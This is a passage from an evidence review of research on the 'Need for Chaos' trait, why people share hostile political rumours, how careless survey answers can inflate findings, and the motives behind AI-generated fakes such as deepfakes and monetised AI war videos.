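These differences are small. One step on a seven-point scale is about 0.17, so 0.04 is roughly a quarter of a step. Someone three standard deviations above average, which is very high, would be expected to agree with the first two reasons only about three-quarters of a step more than an average person. The figures compare high scorers with low scorers, so they don't show which reason was most popular. A typical chaos-seeker could have rated truth above every other reason and still have rated it slightly lower than other people did.

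High scorers believed the rumours more but were less likely to share them for being true. These findings are compatible, because a person can believe a story and still share it mainly to annoy somebody. But the survey that asked about reasons was also the one where the Need for Chaos had the weakest link with belief, at 2 points. Truth might have mattered more to high scorers in the survey where that link was 15 points, but Petersen and colleagues did not test their reasons there. Respondents to the question about reasons also had to pick rumours even if they would never have shared any, so some were explaining something they wouldn't do.

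A further survey examined why people share rumours about their own party. A Democrat might share an ugly story about Democrats out of loyalty, to show what lies Republicans tell. Petersen and colleagues therefore offered respondents two reasons for sharing each story they chose. One was to mobilise people against the corrupt politicians in the story, and the other was to mobilise people against the liars on the other side who spread it.

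Among people with the lowest Need for Chaos, the answers depended heavily on party. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to say they would use a story about Democrats against corrupt Democrats, while Democrats preferred to use it to expose Republican lies. The parties differed by about 35 points out of 100 on each reason. This gap narrowed as the Need for Chaos rose, and at the very top of the scale supporters of both parties agreed strongly with both reasons, so Democrats there were as ready as Republicans to use a rumour against Democratic politicians.

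This is the best evidence that chaos-seekers aim at the whole political class. The gap starts out much larger than the quarter-steps in the other survey, and its narrowing was statistically significant for both reasons and both kinds of rumour. However, few people score near the top of the scale. In the researchers' first sample, the highest possible score was nearly four standard deviations above the average, so the claim that the gap closes completely relies on a statistical model's predictions for a very small group.

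The two reasons also conflict, because a story that proves corruption would have to be true, while an example of the other side's lies would have to be false. Someone who strongly agrees with both may not care whether the story is true as long as it hurts someone, or may simply agree with any statement in a survey.

Petersen and colleagues found other signs that the hostility is real. Partisans with a high Need for Chaos disliked the politicians and ordinary voters of both parties. These partisans felt that their own party had abandoned them, and the researchers think they share damaging rumours about it to punish it.

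### People who admit to sharing falsehoods

*By any memes necessary* and the rumour surveys asked about sharing and belief separately. *Who knowingly shares false political information online?* covered both in a single statement, so the 14 per cent who said they share political information that may be false could include careless people and liars.

The Need for Chaos and a combined score for narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism were the strongest predictors, each with a β of .18. Feeling powerful when posting on social media came next, at .14, followed by paranoia at .11. Party, ideology and the strength of people's political views made no clear difference.

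These figures cover only 1,466 of the 2,001 respondents. *Appendix for “Who knowingly shares false information online?”* (Littrell, Klofstad and colleagues, 2023) explains that the researchers asked about feeling powerful only if respondents said they ever post on social media. People who post are arguably the right group for studying how rumours spread, but the result doesn't describe Americans in general. The appendix also reports that, with everything else in the analysis held constant, people who scored one point higher on a five-point Need for Chaos scale scored about a fifth of a point higher on the five-point sharing question.

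A study that asked about deliberate sharing more precisely did not find a clear link with Need for Chaos. For *Individual differences in sharing false political information on social media* (2024), Buchanan, Perach and colleagues asked 614 American social media users whether they had ever shared a political story that they later discovered was false, and whether they had ever shared one they thought was false at the time. About 16 per cent said yes to the first question and 10 per cent to the second. The researchers had predicted that people with a higher Need for Chaos would be more likely to have shared falsehoods deliberately.

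The odds of deliberate sharing were 27 per cent higher for each extra point on the seven-point Need for Chaos scale, but the plausible range ran from 7 per cent lower to 74 per cent higher. The survey therefore neither established a link nor ruled one out. Need for Chaos correlated slightly more strongly with accidental sharing (0.11) than with deliberate sharing (0.06), the opposite of what the theory would imply, though both correlations are tiny.

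Differences between the samples could explain some of the disagreement. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the average Need for Chaos was about 0.28 in the survey by Littrell and colleagues and 0.09 in the one by Buchanan and colleagues, whose respondents were young and 77 per cent women. Scores were also more than twice as spread out in the first survey. The second survey included hardly any chaos-seekers, and only 62 respondents admitted to deliberate sharing, so researchers can't learn much from it about why chaos-seekers share rumours.

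Buchanan and colleagues suspect that positive schizotypy, a tendency towards suspicion, odd perceptions and magical thinking, explains some of the sharing attributed to the Need for Chaos. The two traits correlated at 0.35 in their survey, and schizotypy predicted both accidental and deliberate sharing when they analysed all the variables together. Schizotypy could account for part of the link between the Need for Chaos and sharing, but probably not all of it. Littrell and colleagues held paranoia constant, which overlaps with the suspicious side of schizotypy, and the Need for Chaos was still tied as the strongest predictor.

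The wording of the questions may matter most. People who never think about whether a story is true could honestly say that they share things that may be false, but deny ever sharing something they thought was false at the time. If chaos-seekers are mostly like this, they would stand out in the first survey but not in the second. They would also be more often careless about the truth than lying, which fits their slightly lower interest in truth as a reason for sharing.

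### Fun, distrust or belief

The surveys are consistent with at least three explanations for why high scorers share hostile rumours. They may enjoy upsetting people, distrust everyone in power, or believe the rumours.

Sharing rumours to amuse friends had the same small link with the Need for Chaos as sharing them to mobilise people, which supports fun as a motive. In a second survey, Buchanan and colleagues asked people who had shared a false story to rate their reasons for sharing it. The table shows the average ratings, from 1 (never for this reason) to 5 (very often).

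| Reason | Shared by accident (127 people) | Shared deliberately (67 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 2.75 | 3.43 |
| Fighting false information | 2.53 | 3.02 |
| Helping or informing people | 3.32 | 2.86 |
| Expressing political views | 3.21 | 2.78 |
| Raising awareness | 2.47 | 2.59 |
| Attacking or manipulating others | 1.54 | 1.80 |

Entertainment was the top reason for deliberate sharing, and attacking others came last. But people can want to be funny without being cruel, and a joke is easier to admit to than malice. The survey did not measure the Need for Chaos, so few of the 67 deliberate sharers may have been chaos-seekers.

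Results from Littrell and colleagues suggest that sadism doesn't fully explain why chaos-seekers share rumours. Their combined score for dark traits covered sadism by asking whether people agreed that some people deserve to suffer and that it is funny when idiots fall over. Among people with the same dark-trait score, those with a higher Need for Chaos were still more likely to admit sharing rumours.

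Distrust of elites fits the finding that chaos-seekers dislike both parties and feel abandoned by their own. It also gets some support from behaviour on Twitter. Berriche (2024), in *Tu crois que c'est vrai?*, identified everyone on French Twitter who had shared at least one story that fact-checkers had classed as fake. They were a small group, no less educated than other users but more political and more critical of institutions. They also posted a lot of news, which helped them push their own side's views into public debate. This makes them seem more like committed partisans than people who would attack any party. People can also criticise institutions without wanting to destroy them, so the French evidence supports the distrust account better than it supports the Need for Chaos.

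Belief is the best-supported reason for sharing rumours in general, because it predicted sharing better than anything else in *By any memes necessary*. It explains less well why chaos-seekers differ from other people, since they were more willing to share even after the researchers accounted for belief. Fun and distrust might explain the remaining difference, but existing surveys don't clearly support one over the other.

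The accounts can also all apply to one person, who might think politicians are capable of anything, find a rumour funny and hope it ruins someone. An experiment could test the role of belief by telling a random half of respondents that a rumour is false before asking everyone whether they would share it. If belief explains the extra sharing, most of the gap between high and low scorers should disappear among those who were told.

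### What people say they would share and what they do share

Nearly everything known about the Need for Chaos and rumours comes from self-reports. No published study seems to match individuals' Need for Chaos scores with the rumours they actually post. Petersen and colleagues call their reliance on self-reports "a clear limitation", but cite work by Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand in which willingness to share political articles, as reported in surveys, correlated with actual sharing on Twitter. This is good evidence that survey answers bear some relation to online behaviour, but the relation may be weaker for chaos-seekers, who might exaggerate because they enjoy sounding dangerous.

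Littrell and colleagues defend their question partly by noting that similar proportions of people admit to other kinds of dishonesty. In one earlier study, 14.1 per cent said they told at least one big lie a day. But the two figures could come from different people, and their similarity is little evidence that either group is telling the truth. The researchers' better argument is that people who say they lie a lot tend to lie more in tests, although those tests did not involve political posts.

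Two further studies by Buchanan and colleagues give reason for caution. In the first, 627 Trump voters looked at five true and five false political stories, said which they would consider sharing, and then rated how likely each was to be true. On average, they would have considered sharing 1.4 false stories they had not identified as untrue and 0.5 they thought were probably untrue. The number of false stories people would consider sharing despite thinking them probably untrue had a correlation of only 0.17 with their admissions of having knowingly shared falsehoods in the past, so two reasonable measures of deliberate sharing identified largely different people.

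People who said they share political material to attack or manipulate others were considerably more likely to admit having deliberately shared falsehoods in the past (a correlation of 0.40), but only slightly more likely to choose to share stories they thought were untrue (0.13). Buchanan and colleagues suggest that such people may be more willing to approve of sharing falsehoods, or to admit it, without doing it much more often. The same could be true of people who say society should be burned to the ground. If so, surveys like the one by Littrell and colleagues would overstate how much the Need for Chaos matters.

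In the other study, Buchanan and colleagues got permission from 113 American Twitter users to compare their 100 most recent retweets with a database of fact-checked claims. Seventeen had shared at least one false story without trying to debunk it. People who admitted to sharing false stories by accident had posted more of them (a correlation of 0.23), but admitting to deliberate sharing was almost unrelated to what people had posted (−0.06). The study was much smaller than planned, and only 15 people admitted to deliberate sharing, so the second result is weak evidence. The researchers did not measure the Need for Chaos either, but their method would work for it.

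Even an accurate measure of people's intentions would leave out how often they post and how many others see their posts. A person who "might share" a rumour could do so once a year to a dozen relatives, or every day to thousands of strangers. Berriche's French sharers were influential partly because they posted so much. A small difference in willingness to share could greatly change what other people see if chaos-seekers are unusually active, but it might hardly matter if most of them rarely post.

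The surveys also asked only about passing on stories that somebody else had written. The rumour surveys ended in February 2022, before convincing AI image generators were widely available, and none of the others asked about AI-generated material. Somebody who would share a damaging rumour would probably also share a damaging AI picture. But making the picture takes more initiative than sharing it, and a high score on the Need for Chaos scale may predict much less well who makes one.

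## How far careless survey answers could explain the findings

People fill in the Need for Chaos questionnaire online, often for a small payment, and some tick boxes without reading. Even a few careless respondents can greatly distort an estimate of how many people would like society burned to the ground, because so few people sincerely agree. The same number would hardly affect a poll about voting.

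### Why rare attitudes are easy to overcount

Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey question about whether society should be burned to the ground. Sixty of them answer carelessly, and half of those happen to tick "agree". Of the other 940, 2 per cent, or about 19 people, truly agree. The survey therefore records about 49 people as agreeing, 30 of whom weren't paying attention. The measured rate is 4.9 per cent, more than double the true rate.

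The error is so large because nearly everyone disagrees. Careless answers can add many false supporters, but hardly any real supporters exist to be miscounted as disagreeing. When an opinion is more common, the errors in each direction start to cancel out. The table shows how the same 60 careless respondents affect the results for opinions of different popularity.

| Attentive people who agree | What the survey reports | Careless people among those who agree |
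|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 61% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 24% |
| 30% | 31.2% | 10% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 6% |

In *Surviving the screens*, Blatte and Schaffner (2026) found careless answers in the Cooperative Election Study, a large American academic survey run by YouGov. They looked for people who supported both always allowing abortion and banning it in all circumstances, or both more police and fewer. About 2 per cent contradicted themselves on both topics, and another 7 to 8 per cent did so on one, even though YouGov had already removed people who rushed, skipped too many questions or typed nonsense.

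Removing people who contradicted themselves barely changed the estimates of the national vote. But 240 of the 839 people who identified as transgender had contradicted themselves at least once, probably because some had ticked "yes" to the question about being transgender without reading it. When Blatte and Schaffner removed those 240, Biden's lead over Trump in the group grew from 59 to 69 points. People who want society burned are also a very small group, so careless answers could distort estimates of their politics just as badly.

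### How carelessness creates correlations

Some careless respondents agree with statements regardless of what they say, which is called acquiescence bias. Others click at random. Survey trolls deliberately give joking or insincere answers, and may pick the most shocking answer available.

All three kinds tend to score high on the Need for Chaos scale. Someone who clicks at random will average about 4 out of 7, which is about one and a half standard deviations above the average in the first American sample, because most people score low. Someone who strongly agrees with everything would be nearly four standard deviations above that average.

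Careless answers can make two unrelated attitudes look connected. Suppose that 10 per cent of the 940 attentive people share political stories they doubt, whether or not they want society to burn. Now add the 60 careless people, half of whom agree with both statements and half with neither. Among those who say society should burn, 65 per cent now also admit sharing doubtful stories, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. The correlation is 0.36, entirely because of the careless answers. If the 60 people click at random instead, the correlation is still 0.15, because they agree with each statement more often than the attentive people, few of whom hold either attitude.

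Similar arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much carelessness could add to the 10-point link between the Need for Chaos and willingness to share rumours. The amount added is p(1 − p) × C × S, where p is the proportion of careless people, C is how far their chaos scores exceed everyone else's in standard deviations, and S is how far their sharing scores exceed everyone else's in points. Suppose attentive people average 20 out of 100 on willingness to share. If 6 per cent of the sample click at random, C is about 1.6 and S is 30, which adds about 3 points to the link. If 2 per cent strongly agree with everything, C is about 3.9 and S is 80, which adds about 6 points. A small number of people who agree with everything can therefore inflate the link more than a larger number who click at random.

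### How large the bias is

Researchers can measure acquiescence bias by comparing responses to a statement and its opposite. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, did this with 53 questions in six American and Chinese surveys. For each question, they randomly gave people one of the two versions, for example that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump or that he had not. If people responded only to the content, the proportion agreeing with one version would match the proportion rejecting the other.

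The two proportions differed on most questions. The bias inflated estimates of false beliefs by up to 50 per cent, even though every survey had at least one attention check. It was also stronger among very conservative and very liberal people, so it exaggerated differences between the parties. Some of those differences halved when Hill and Roberts used the opposite wording.

Other researchers repeated the experiment in August 2025 on Lucid/Cint, an online marketplace for survey respondents, and on Bovitz–Forthright, a more carefully run panel. The gap between the two wordings was about 12 percentage points on Lucid/Cint and about 5 on Bovitz–Forthright.

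On Lucid/Cint, people who claimed postgraduate degrees were the most likely to agree with whatever they read, although decades of earlier research found that educated people were the least likely to do this. The pattern did not appear on the better panel, where the researchers could check people's education against company records. Many of the supposed postgraduates were therefore probably inattentive or lying about their degrees. Among Lucid/Cint respondents who passed every attention check, the pattern was weaker but still present.

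Pointing out people's mistakes doesn't seem to help much either. Blatte and Schaffner asked some of the people who had supported both more and less police spending whether they had meant to, and 53 per cent said yes. Later in the survey, 33 per cent of those who got this question contradicted themselves about abortion, compared with 35 per cent of those who didn't.

### Signs of careless answering in the chaos surveys

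The survey in *Who knowingly shares false political information online?* is the most exposed to these problems. It found that 14 per cent of Americans say they share political information they doubt. It recruited people through Cint and another company, Dynata, and asked them to agree or disagree with a single statement. The researchers used six attention checks and removed people who finished in less than half the expected time. They worried that 14 per cent might be too low, since people who spread falsehoods might lie about it. Careless answers, however, would make it too high.

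Hill and Roberts correct for acquiescence bias by assuming that it shifts the results of the two wordings equally in opposite directions, so that the truth lies halfway between them. A 12-point gap would then mean that the agree-worded version is about 6 points too high, which would reduce the 14 per cent to about 8. This is only a rough guess, and the correction may be too large, because people probably know better whether they share doubtful stories than whether the Pope endorsed somebody, and so have less reason to fall back on "agree".

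The survey's other results are also suspicious. People who admitted sharing doubtful information were warmer towards both main parties and both Trump and Biden. The table shows how strongly some other answers correlated with admitting this.

| Other answer | Correlation with admitted sharing |
|---|---|
| Might run for political office one day | 0.52 |
| Warm feelings towards the QAnon conspiracy movement | 0.45 |
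| Took part in civil disobedience | 0.44 |
| Warm feelings towards Vladimir Putin | 0.40 |
| Contacted an elected official | 0.24 |
| Warm feelings towards the Democratic Party | 0.13 |
| Warm feelings towards the Republican Party | 0.13 |
| Follows politics | 0.05 |

The researchers interpret this as showing politically ambitious people with extreme views. Careless answering could produce much the same order, though the paper doesn't draw this inference. A random answer would usually be much higher than the typical answer on questions about liking QAnon or running for office, because most people give the lowest answers, but close to typical on a question about following politics. Real extremism could explain the warmth towards QAnon and Putin, but it doesn't easily explain liking both main parties.

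Carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Even if careless people scored two standard deviations above everyone else on both questions, they would have to make up about 15 per cent of the sample to produce a correlation of 0.52 on their own, which is a large share to have passed six attention checks.

Other research on the Need for Chaos has recruited participants from similar sources. *Mindset to gain?* (Fitz, Stecula and colleagues, 2025) drew one of its two samples from Lucid, where 650 of 3,463 people failed an attention check. It lists *By any memes necessary*, the study that separated belief from sharing, among earlier research that used Lucid.

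Careless answers may also affect findings about who wants chaos. The people who contradicted themselves in the Cooperative Election Study were younger and less interested in politics than other respondents. Young and Arceneaux found high chaos scores among people under 40 and those who pay little attention to politics. Some of this overlap could come from how young people fill in surveys, though they may well be angrier at society too.

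### The defence of the scale

Petersen and colleagues anticipated that some people might agree with statements regardless of content (acquiescence bias), and their most convincing answer comes from one of the rumour surveys. It asked people to agree or disagree that they would never share a rumour, rather than whether they might share it. Someone who agrees with everything would then score high on the Need for Chaos and low on willingness to share, which would weaken the link between the two. The link still appeared, so a habit of agreeing can't explain it in that survey, although random clicking could still account for some of it.

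The researchers added two statements in favour of order to the scale, but these are a weaker safeguard. Someone who strongly agrees with all nine statements scores 0.78 on a range from 0 to 1, because seven of the nine count towards chaos. The average was about 0.22 in a later sample, so that person would still look like an extreme chaos-seeker. To cancel out the habit of agreeing, the scale would need as many statements for order as for chaos. The statements for order would also need to be better, since Bertrams and Krispenz found that these two worked badly in German.

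Reversed statements don't catch trolls either, because a troll can work out which answer is shocking. In another rumour survey, Petersen and colleagues therefore kept only people who said they never give joking or insincere answers. They also removed people who gave identical ratings to Bernie Sanders, Ted Cruz, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. High scorers were still more willing to share rumours, but the effect was only 4 points, the smallest in any of the surveys. The surveys also differed in their rumours and samples, so the screening may not be why the effect was smaller. Still, 4 points might be a better estimate than 10 of the effect among people who answer properly.

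The researchers also repeated their analyses without the 5 per cent of people who scored highest, to check whether a few extreme answers explained the results. This would remove most people who agree with everything, but also most of those who sincerely want society burned. Many people who click at random would remain because they score near the middle.

Stable scores do not rule out careless answering. A person who always agrees will get the same high score twice, and someone who clicks at random will usually score near the middle both times, well above most other people. Careless answering could also explain why changes in people's chaos scores went with changes in their endorsement of rumours, since someone who paid attention in only one survey would show changes in both measures. However, careless people are less likely to come back for a follow-up. In the Cooperative Election Study,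 about 60 per cent of those who had contradicted themselves twice returned after the election, compared with more than 85 per cent of those who never had.

High scorers gave slightly less weight to truth and slightly more to amusement as reasons for sharing. People who agree with everything can't account for this difference either, because they would have agreed with both reasons. Random clickers could, if most people rated truth highly and amusement low, because random answers would average somewhere in between. Trolls could too, though it may not make sense to separate them completely from chaos-seekers, since someone who says outrageous things in a survey for fun might share outrageous rumours for the same reason.

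Fitz and colleagues found a pattern that is harder to explain by random clicking. They asked people to choose between two deals affecting 6 million jobs, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. Half the respondents saw the outcomes described as jobs preserved, and half saw the same outcomes described as jobs lost. Most people prefer the certain option when thinking about gains and the gamble when thinking about losses. People with a high Need for Chaos did the opposite, whereas random clickers would choose each deal about equally often under either wording.

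The German survey also shows that high scorers don't agree with everything. Scores correlated at 0.33 with a set of left-wing statements about overthrowing the established order, but at −0.12 with statements in favour of censoring offensive opinions. Agreeing raised the score on both sets, so indiscriminate agreement would have made both correlations positive.

### How much of the minority is real

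Careless answering explains the Rebuilders least well. They distinguished between burning institutions and destroying beautiful things, which people who agree with everything or click at random wouldn't do. Their answers are therefore good evidence that a minority is at least open to tearing institutions down.

Most people who answered at random would end up in the Medium Chaos group. Those who agreed with every statement would end up in the High Chaos group, which makes up 5 per cent of Americans, according to Science News. In YouGov's later surveys, 2 per cent of people contradicted themselves twice. If the same share agreed with everything in the chaos survey, they could account for 2 of those 5 percentage points, leaving a true figure nearer 3 per cent.

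The German sample contained no such people, which suggests an even lower figure. If the High Chaos group made up more than about 0.4 per cent of the people such a sample represents, the sample would probably have included at least one member. German-speaking survey-takers may well differ from the American public, but the size of the group is still one of the least certain findings in this research. Even 0.4 per cent of American adults would be about a million people, though, so a group that small could still spread a lot of rumours.

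Nobody seems to have published the test that would best settle this question. Researchers would give a random half of a high-quality panel the opposite of each chaos statement, such as that society should not be burned to the ground, then compare the two halves to see how much of the agreement comes from a habit of agreeing. A few pairs of contradictory questions elsewhere in the survey would help identify people who click at random, and researchers could then check whether the link with sharing rumours remains without them.

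## Who makes and shares AI-generated falsehoods, and for what reasons

No published study appears to have combined the Need for Chaos questionnaire with questions about making or sharing synthetic media. Research on the questionnaire, starting with *A “Need for Chaos” and the Sharing of Hostile Political Rumors*, has dealt with ordinary rumours. Studies of AI fakes have mostly counted posts or measured belief, and few have measured a desire for disorder.

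The remaining evidence is therefore indirect. It can show which other motives are common and whether people treat AI fakes differently from older kinds of falsehood, but not how many fakes come from people trying to cause chaos.

### AI-made falsehoods on X

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed 91,452 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025. Users had corrected each post through Community Notes, a system that publishes a note only when people with differing views rate it helpful. Based on the notes, a language model classified 4,577 of the posts, or 5 per cent, as containing AI-generated material.

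The researchers then had a language model rate 3,000 of the posts, half of them AI-made, for topic, tone and believability. The table shows those ratings, along with the average follower count of accounts in the full dataset.

| | AI-made posts | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| About entertainment | 30% | 17% |
| About health | 2% | 9% |
| Positive in tone | 24% | 16% |
| Negative in tone | 43% | 51% |
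| Highly believable | 45% | 42% |
| Hardly believable | 32% | 30% |
| Average followers of the account | 586,000 | 951,000 |

AI-made posts were more cheerful than other misleading posts and more often about entertainment, but about as likely to concern politics. Drolsbach and Pröllochs describe them as slightly less believable, but the ratings are mixed. AI-made posts were a little more common at both ends of the believability scale and less common in the middle.

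The AI-made posts came from smaller accounts but spread further. After the researchers adjusted for account size and age, media type and month, AI-made posts had about 10 per cent more views, 11 per cent more reposts and 34 per cent more likes. Reposts rose roughly in line with views, so people who saw an AI fake were probably about as likely to repost it as people who saw another kind of falsehood. Likes rose much more than views, as one would expect if many of the fakes were fun to look at.

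None of this shows why anyone posted the videos, because a language model would give the same video the same ratings whether the person who posted it wanted laughs, money or revenge. The cheerful tone is only weak evidence against the idea that AI fakes come mainly from people who want to frighten or enrage the public, since people who want to cause chaos also like to amuse their friends.

The dataset also leaves out most of the people this section is about. It describes the accounts that published the posts, not the people who reposted them. Community Notes tends to catch posts that many people see, and those in the dataset averaged more than 2 million views each, so someone who forwards fakes to a few dozen followers would hardly ever appear.

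There is also some doubt about which posts were AI-made. Three research assistants checked 400 of them and saw AI-generated content in 75 per cent of those the model classed as AI-made, but also in 22 per cent of the rest. If the assistants were right, about a quarter of all the posts contained AI material, the model missed most of it, and the real differences between AI fakes and other falsehoods could be nearly twice as large as those in the table. But the assistants often disagreed with one another, and they may have been too suspicious.

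### Do people share AI fakes more readily?

Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, tested whether people respond differently to falsehoods that AI has written and illustrated. They surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. Each person saw eight short news items about the war in Ukraine, half of them true and half false. People had written half of the true items and half of the false ones, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced the rest, including the pictures. Respondents didn't know which were which.

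Participants rated how real each item seemed and how likely they were to share it, on a scale from 1 to 4. AI-made items averaged 2.40 for seeming real and 1.86 for sharing, compared with 2.34 and 1.84 for human-made items. Whether an item was true made more difference than whether AI had made it. False items scored 0.45 points lower than true ones on seeming real, but only 0.18 points lower on sharing.

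This suggests that findings about ordinary rumours should apply fairly well to AI-made ones, at least when people don't know that AI was involved. But the experiment tested only AI's new versions of existing headlines. It didn't test convincing photographs of events that never happened, which are the fakes that worry people most.

Stefkovics and Gere recruited their respondents through Cint, a source with a serious problem of careless answers, so their figure of 26 per cent willing to share the false items may be too high. The finding of similar results for human-made and AI-made items is more reliable, because the same people rated both and it also held among those who passed an attention check.

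An earlier American experiment on COVID-19 stories, which Stefkovics and Gere discuss, had a slightly different result. People found the AI-made falsehoods less believable than the human-made ones but were about as willing to share them. Both experiments fit the survey evidence that belief and sharing are only weakly related.

### Anger and hatred

In two online experiments with 487 and 479 people, *Domain-specific emotional effects of deepfakes on news-sharing behaviour* found that making a news story's AI-generated picture more negative, without changing the story, made people more willing to share political stories but not entertainment stories. Replacing a negative picture with a milder one reduced willingness to share the political stories, even among people who were initially inclined to share them.

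Chaos-seekers might be especially drawn to ugly political pictures, but so might people who want to warn their friends or hurt the other party. The experiments show that the picture itself affects sharing, and generative AI lets anyone make a picture as upsetting as they like.

For *Examining the motivations of sharing political deepfake videos* (2023), Sharma, Jain and colleagues made a fictional deepfake video and surveyed 310 people in India about it. People whose views clashed with a party's were more likely to hate it, and those who hated it were more willing to share the video. They were also less inclined to verify the video first, which accounted for part of the link between hatred and sharing.

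The link between hatred and sharing was stronger among people who placed more weight on moral principles. The researchers suggest that these people consider the party immoral and see sharing the video as a way to punish it. If so, appealing to their conscience might not stop them from sharing it.

Unlike chaos-seekers, some people who share fakes have a particular enemy, but the two groups might be hard to tell apart when only one fake is circulating. A survey could separate them by showing people deepfakes of both sides and measuring their Need for Chaos.

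### What makers of sexual deepfakes say about their reasons

In a British survey, *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), 8 per cent of people said they had made a deepfake. That figure includes harmless face-swaps with friends, and the tools have become much easier to use since then.

Researchers have asked makers of sexual deepfakes about their reasons more directly than makers of other AI-generated falsehoods. *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 3.2 per cent of them said they had made, shared or threatened to share AI-generated sexual images of someone without their permission.

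People who made the images most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or were showing off, while people who shared them most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. Fewer said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation (22 per cent of makers and 26 per cent of sharers) or did it for money (12 per cent and 20 per cent).

Research on why people share rumours rarely mentions curiosity about the technology, since forwarding a text message gives people little to experiment with. Such curiosity may also be important for political fakes. Somebody could make a picture of a politician in handcuffs mainly to see whether the software will do it, then post it because it turned out well. That person would be spreading misinformation without any political aim or desire for disorder.

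About a quarter of the people who shared sexual deepfakes wanted to do serious damage, which is the closest the survey comes to a destructive motive. But the most common targets were current or former sexual partners, so many of these people probably had a grudge against one person. That is very different from wanting to ruin the political system, and nothing in the results shows that the same people want both.

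The figures may also be unreliable, because only about 230 people admitted to any of this behaviour. If 1 per cent of the sample ticked "yes" without reading the question, they would make up nearly a third of that group, and their stated reasons would be meaningless.

The reasons people give for making or sharing AI-generated falsehoods may be excuses, even when they are sincere. Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers* describes interviews with 10 perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia. All 10 perpetrators had both made and shared images. According to Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse*, participants understood that such abuse is harmful but had trouble applying this to their own actions. Many blamed the victim, denied what they had done or called it a joke. The X user behind the viral Trump picture also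 said it was a joke, which is easy to say after being caught.

It is also unclear whether makers have unusually unpleasant personalities. Dolan (2022), in *New research links deepfake pornography to psychopathic tendencies*, reported on a study that linked psychopathic traits to making and spreading sexual deepfakes. Marns and Hollett (2026), in *Exploring a potential link between personality traits, sexual assault attitudes*, found only small correlations between dark traits and heterosexual men's willingness to make them, and these were no longer significant after accounting for age and education. Attitudes that excuse or play down sexual assault predicted this willingness better.

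The Need for Chaos overlaps with dark traits, so the later result is a reason not to assume that high scorers will be keen to make fakes. People's views about what is acceptable to do to a particular target may matter more than how much they like destruction in general. The men in that study also said they would be more willing to make deepfakes of celebrities than of people they knew, whereas the people in the survey by Umbach and colleagues had mostly targeted partners. Evidently, people's statements about what they might make are a poor guide to what others have made.

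### The Bondi Beach attack

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. Arsen Ostrovsky, a survivor, gave television interviews at the scene with blood on his face from a bullet that had grazed his head. People then shared an AI-generated picture that seemed to show a make-up artist applying the blood. AAP FactCheck's *AI image pushes Bondi Beach attack conspiracy* found people presenting it as evidence that Ostrovsky was an actor and the attack was staged. The picture received more than 41,000 likes on X, according to Full Fact's *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online*.

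*From Confusion to Extremism* (Lala, 2026) describes two AI videos that also followed the attack. In one, the head of the federal police seemed to say that officers had arrested four Indian nationals. In the other, the premier of New South Wales, speaking in an American accent, seemed to cancel Pakistani visas.

These fakes contradict each other, because a staged attack would leave the police with no gunmen to arrest. A person who wanted confusion might spread all of them. But the same mixture would result if one person hated Jews, another disliked Indians and a third wanted views. Lala argues convincingly that the fakes caused confusion, but that doesn't show that anyone intended it, and she does not identify any of the makers.

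Another falsehood seems more calculated. Ahmed al Ahmed took a gun from one of the attackers, but many people online credited an "Edward Crabtree". *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* (Atkinson, 2025) traced the name to a website set up on the day of the attack. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported signs that AI had helped to create the site, such as an author's photograph that changed whenever the page reloaded. The owner used a privacy service in Reykjavik to hide their identity.

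The timing and secrecy suggest that the owner was trying to exploit the attack, but it is unclear what they hoped to gain. They could have wanted advertising money, wanted to give the credit to someone with an English name, or enjoyed watching a false story spread during a crisis.

### The Iran war

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran in February 2026. The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* quotes Nikita Bier, X's head of product, as saying that the company had found a man in Pakistan running 31 accounts that posted AI videos of the war. All 31 accounts were hacked, and he had renamed them "Iran War Monitor" or something similar.

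X treated this as a financial problem. It stopped sharing advertising revenue with people who posted AI war videos without disclosing that they were AI-generated, and Bier spoke of removing the incentive. Money is a reasonable guess at the man's motive, since running 31 nearly identical accounts looks more like a business than a prank. But this is X's interpretation, and Bier's post did not include the man's own explanation.

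Another man in Pakistan, who ran a Facebook page called Britain Today, did give reporters an explanation. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) describes a video that circulated a week after the war began and got about 400,000 views on Facebook and Instagram. In it, an AI version of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, wore Islamic dress and praised violent Muslim immigrants. The man who posted it was himself a devout Muslim and said he earned about $1,500 a month from the page.

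He told the reporters that his English was poor and that he hadn't checked what was said in the videos. They doubted this, since he could hardly have missed the pictures, and offensive posts stayed on his Instagram account after he had promised to delete them. His claim that he did it for money is easier to believe, since he had paid other creators to teach him how to earn more. He also sent the reporters a tutorial on using one AI tool to find trending news, a second to turn a summary into a video and a third to make the thumbnail.

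The videos were very well suited to setting British people against one another, but their maker probably neither hated Muslims nor wanted unrest. Researchers who had only the videos to go on might well have inferred one of those motives.

### The US midterms

Money was also the motive in one of the best-documented cases from the 2026 American election campaign. "Emily Hart" was an AI-generated blonde Trump supporter who posted on Instagram about deporting immigrants. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, interviewed her creator, a 22-year-old medical student in India who goes by Sam. Mediaite's *Indian Man Made Enough Money for Med School After Tricking Dumb Republicans* reports that he spent less than an hour a day on the account and had never found an easier way to make money online. He also tried an account aimed at liberals, but gave up because it attracted less interest.

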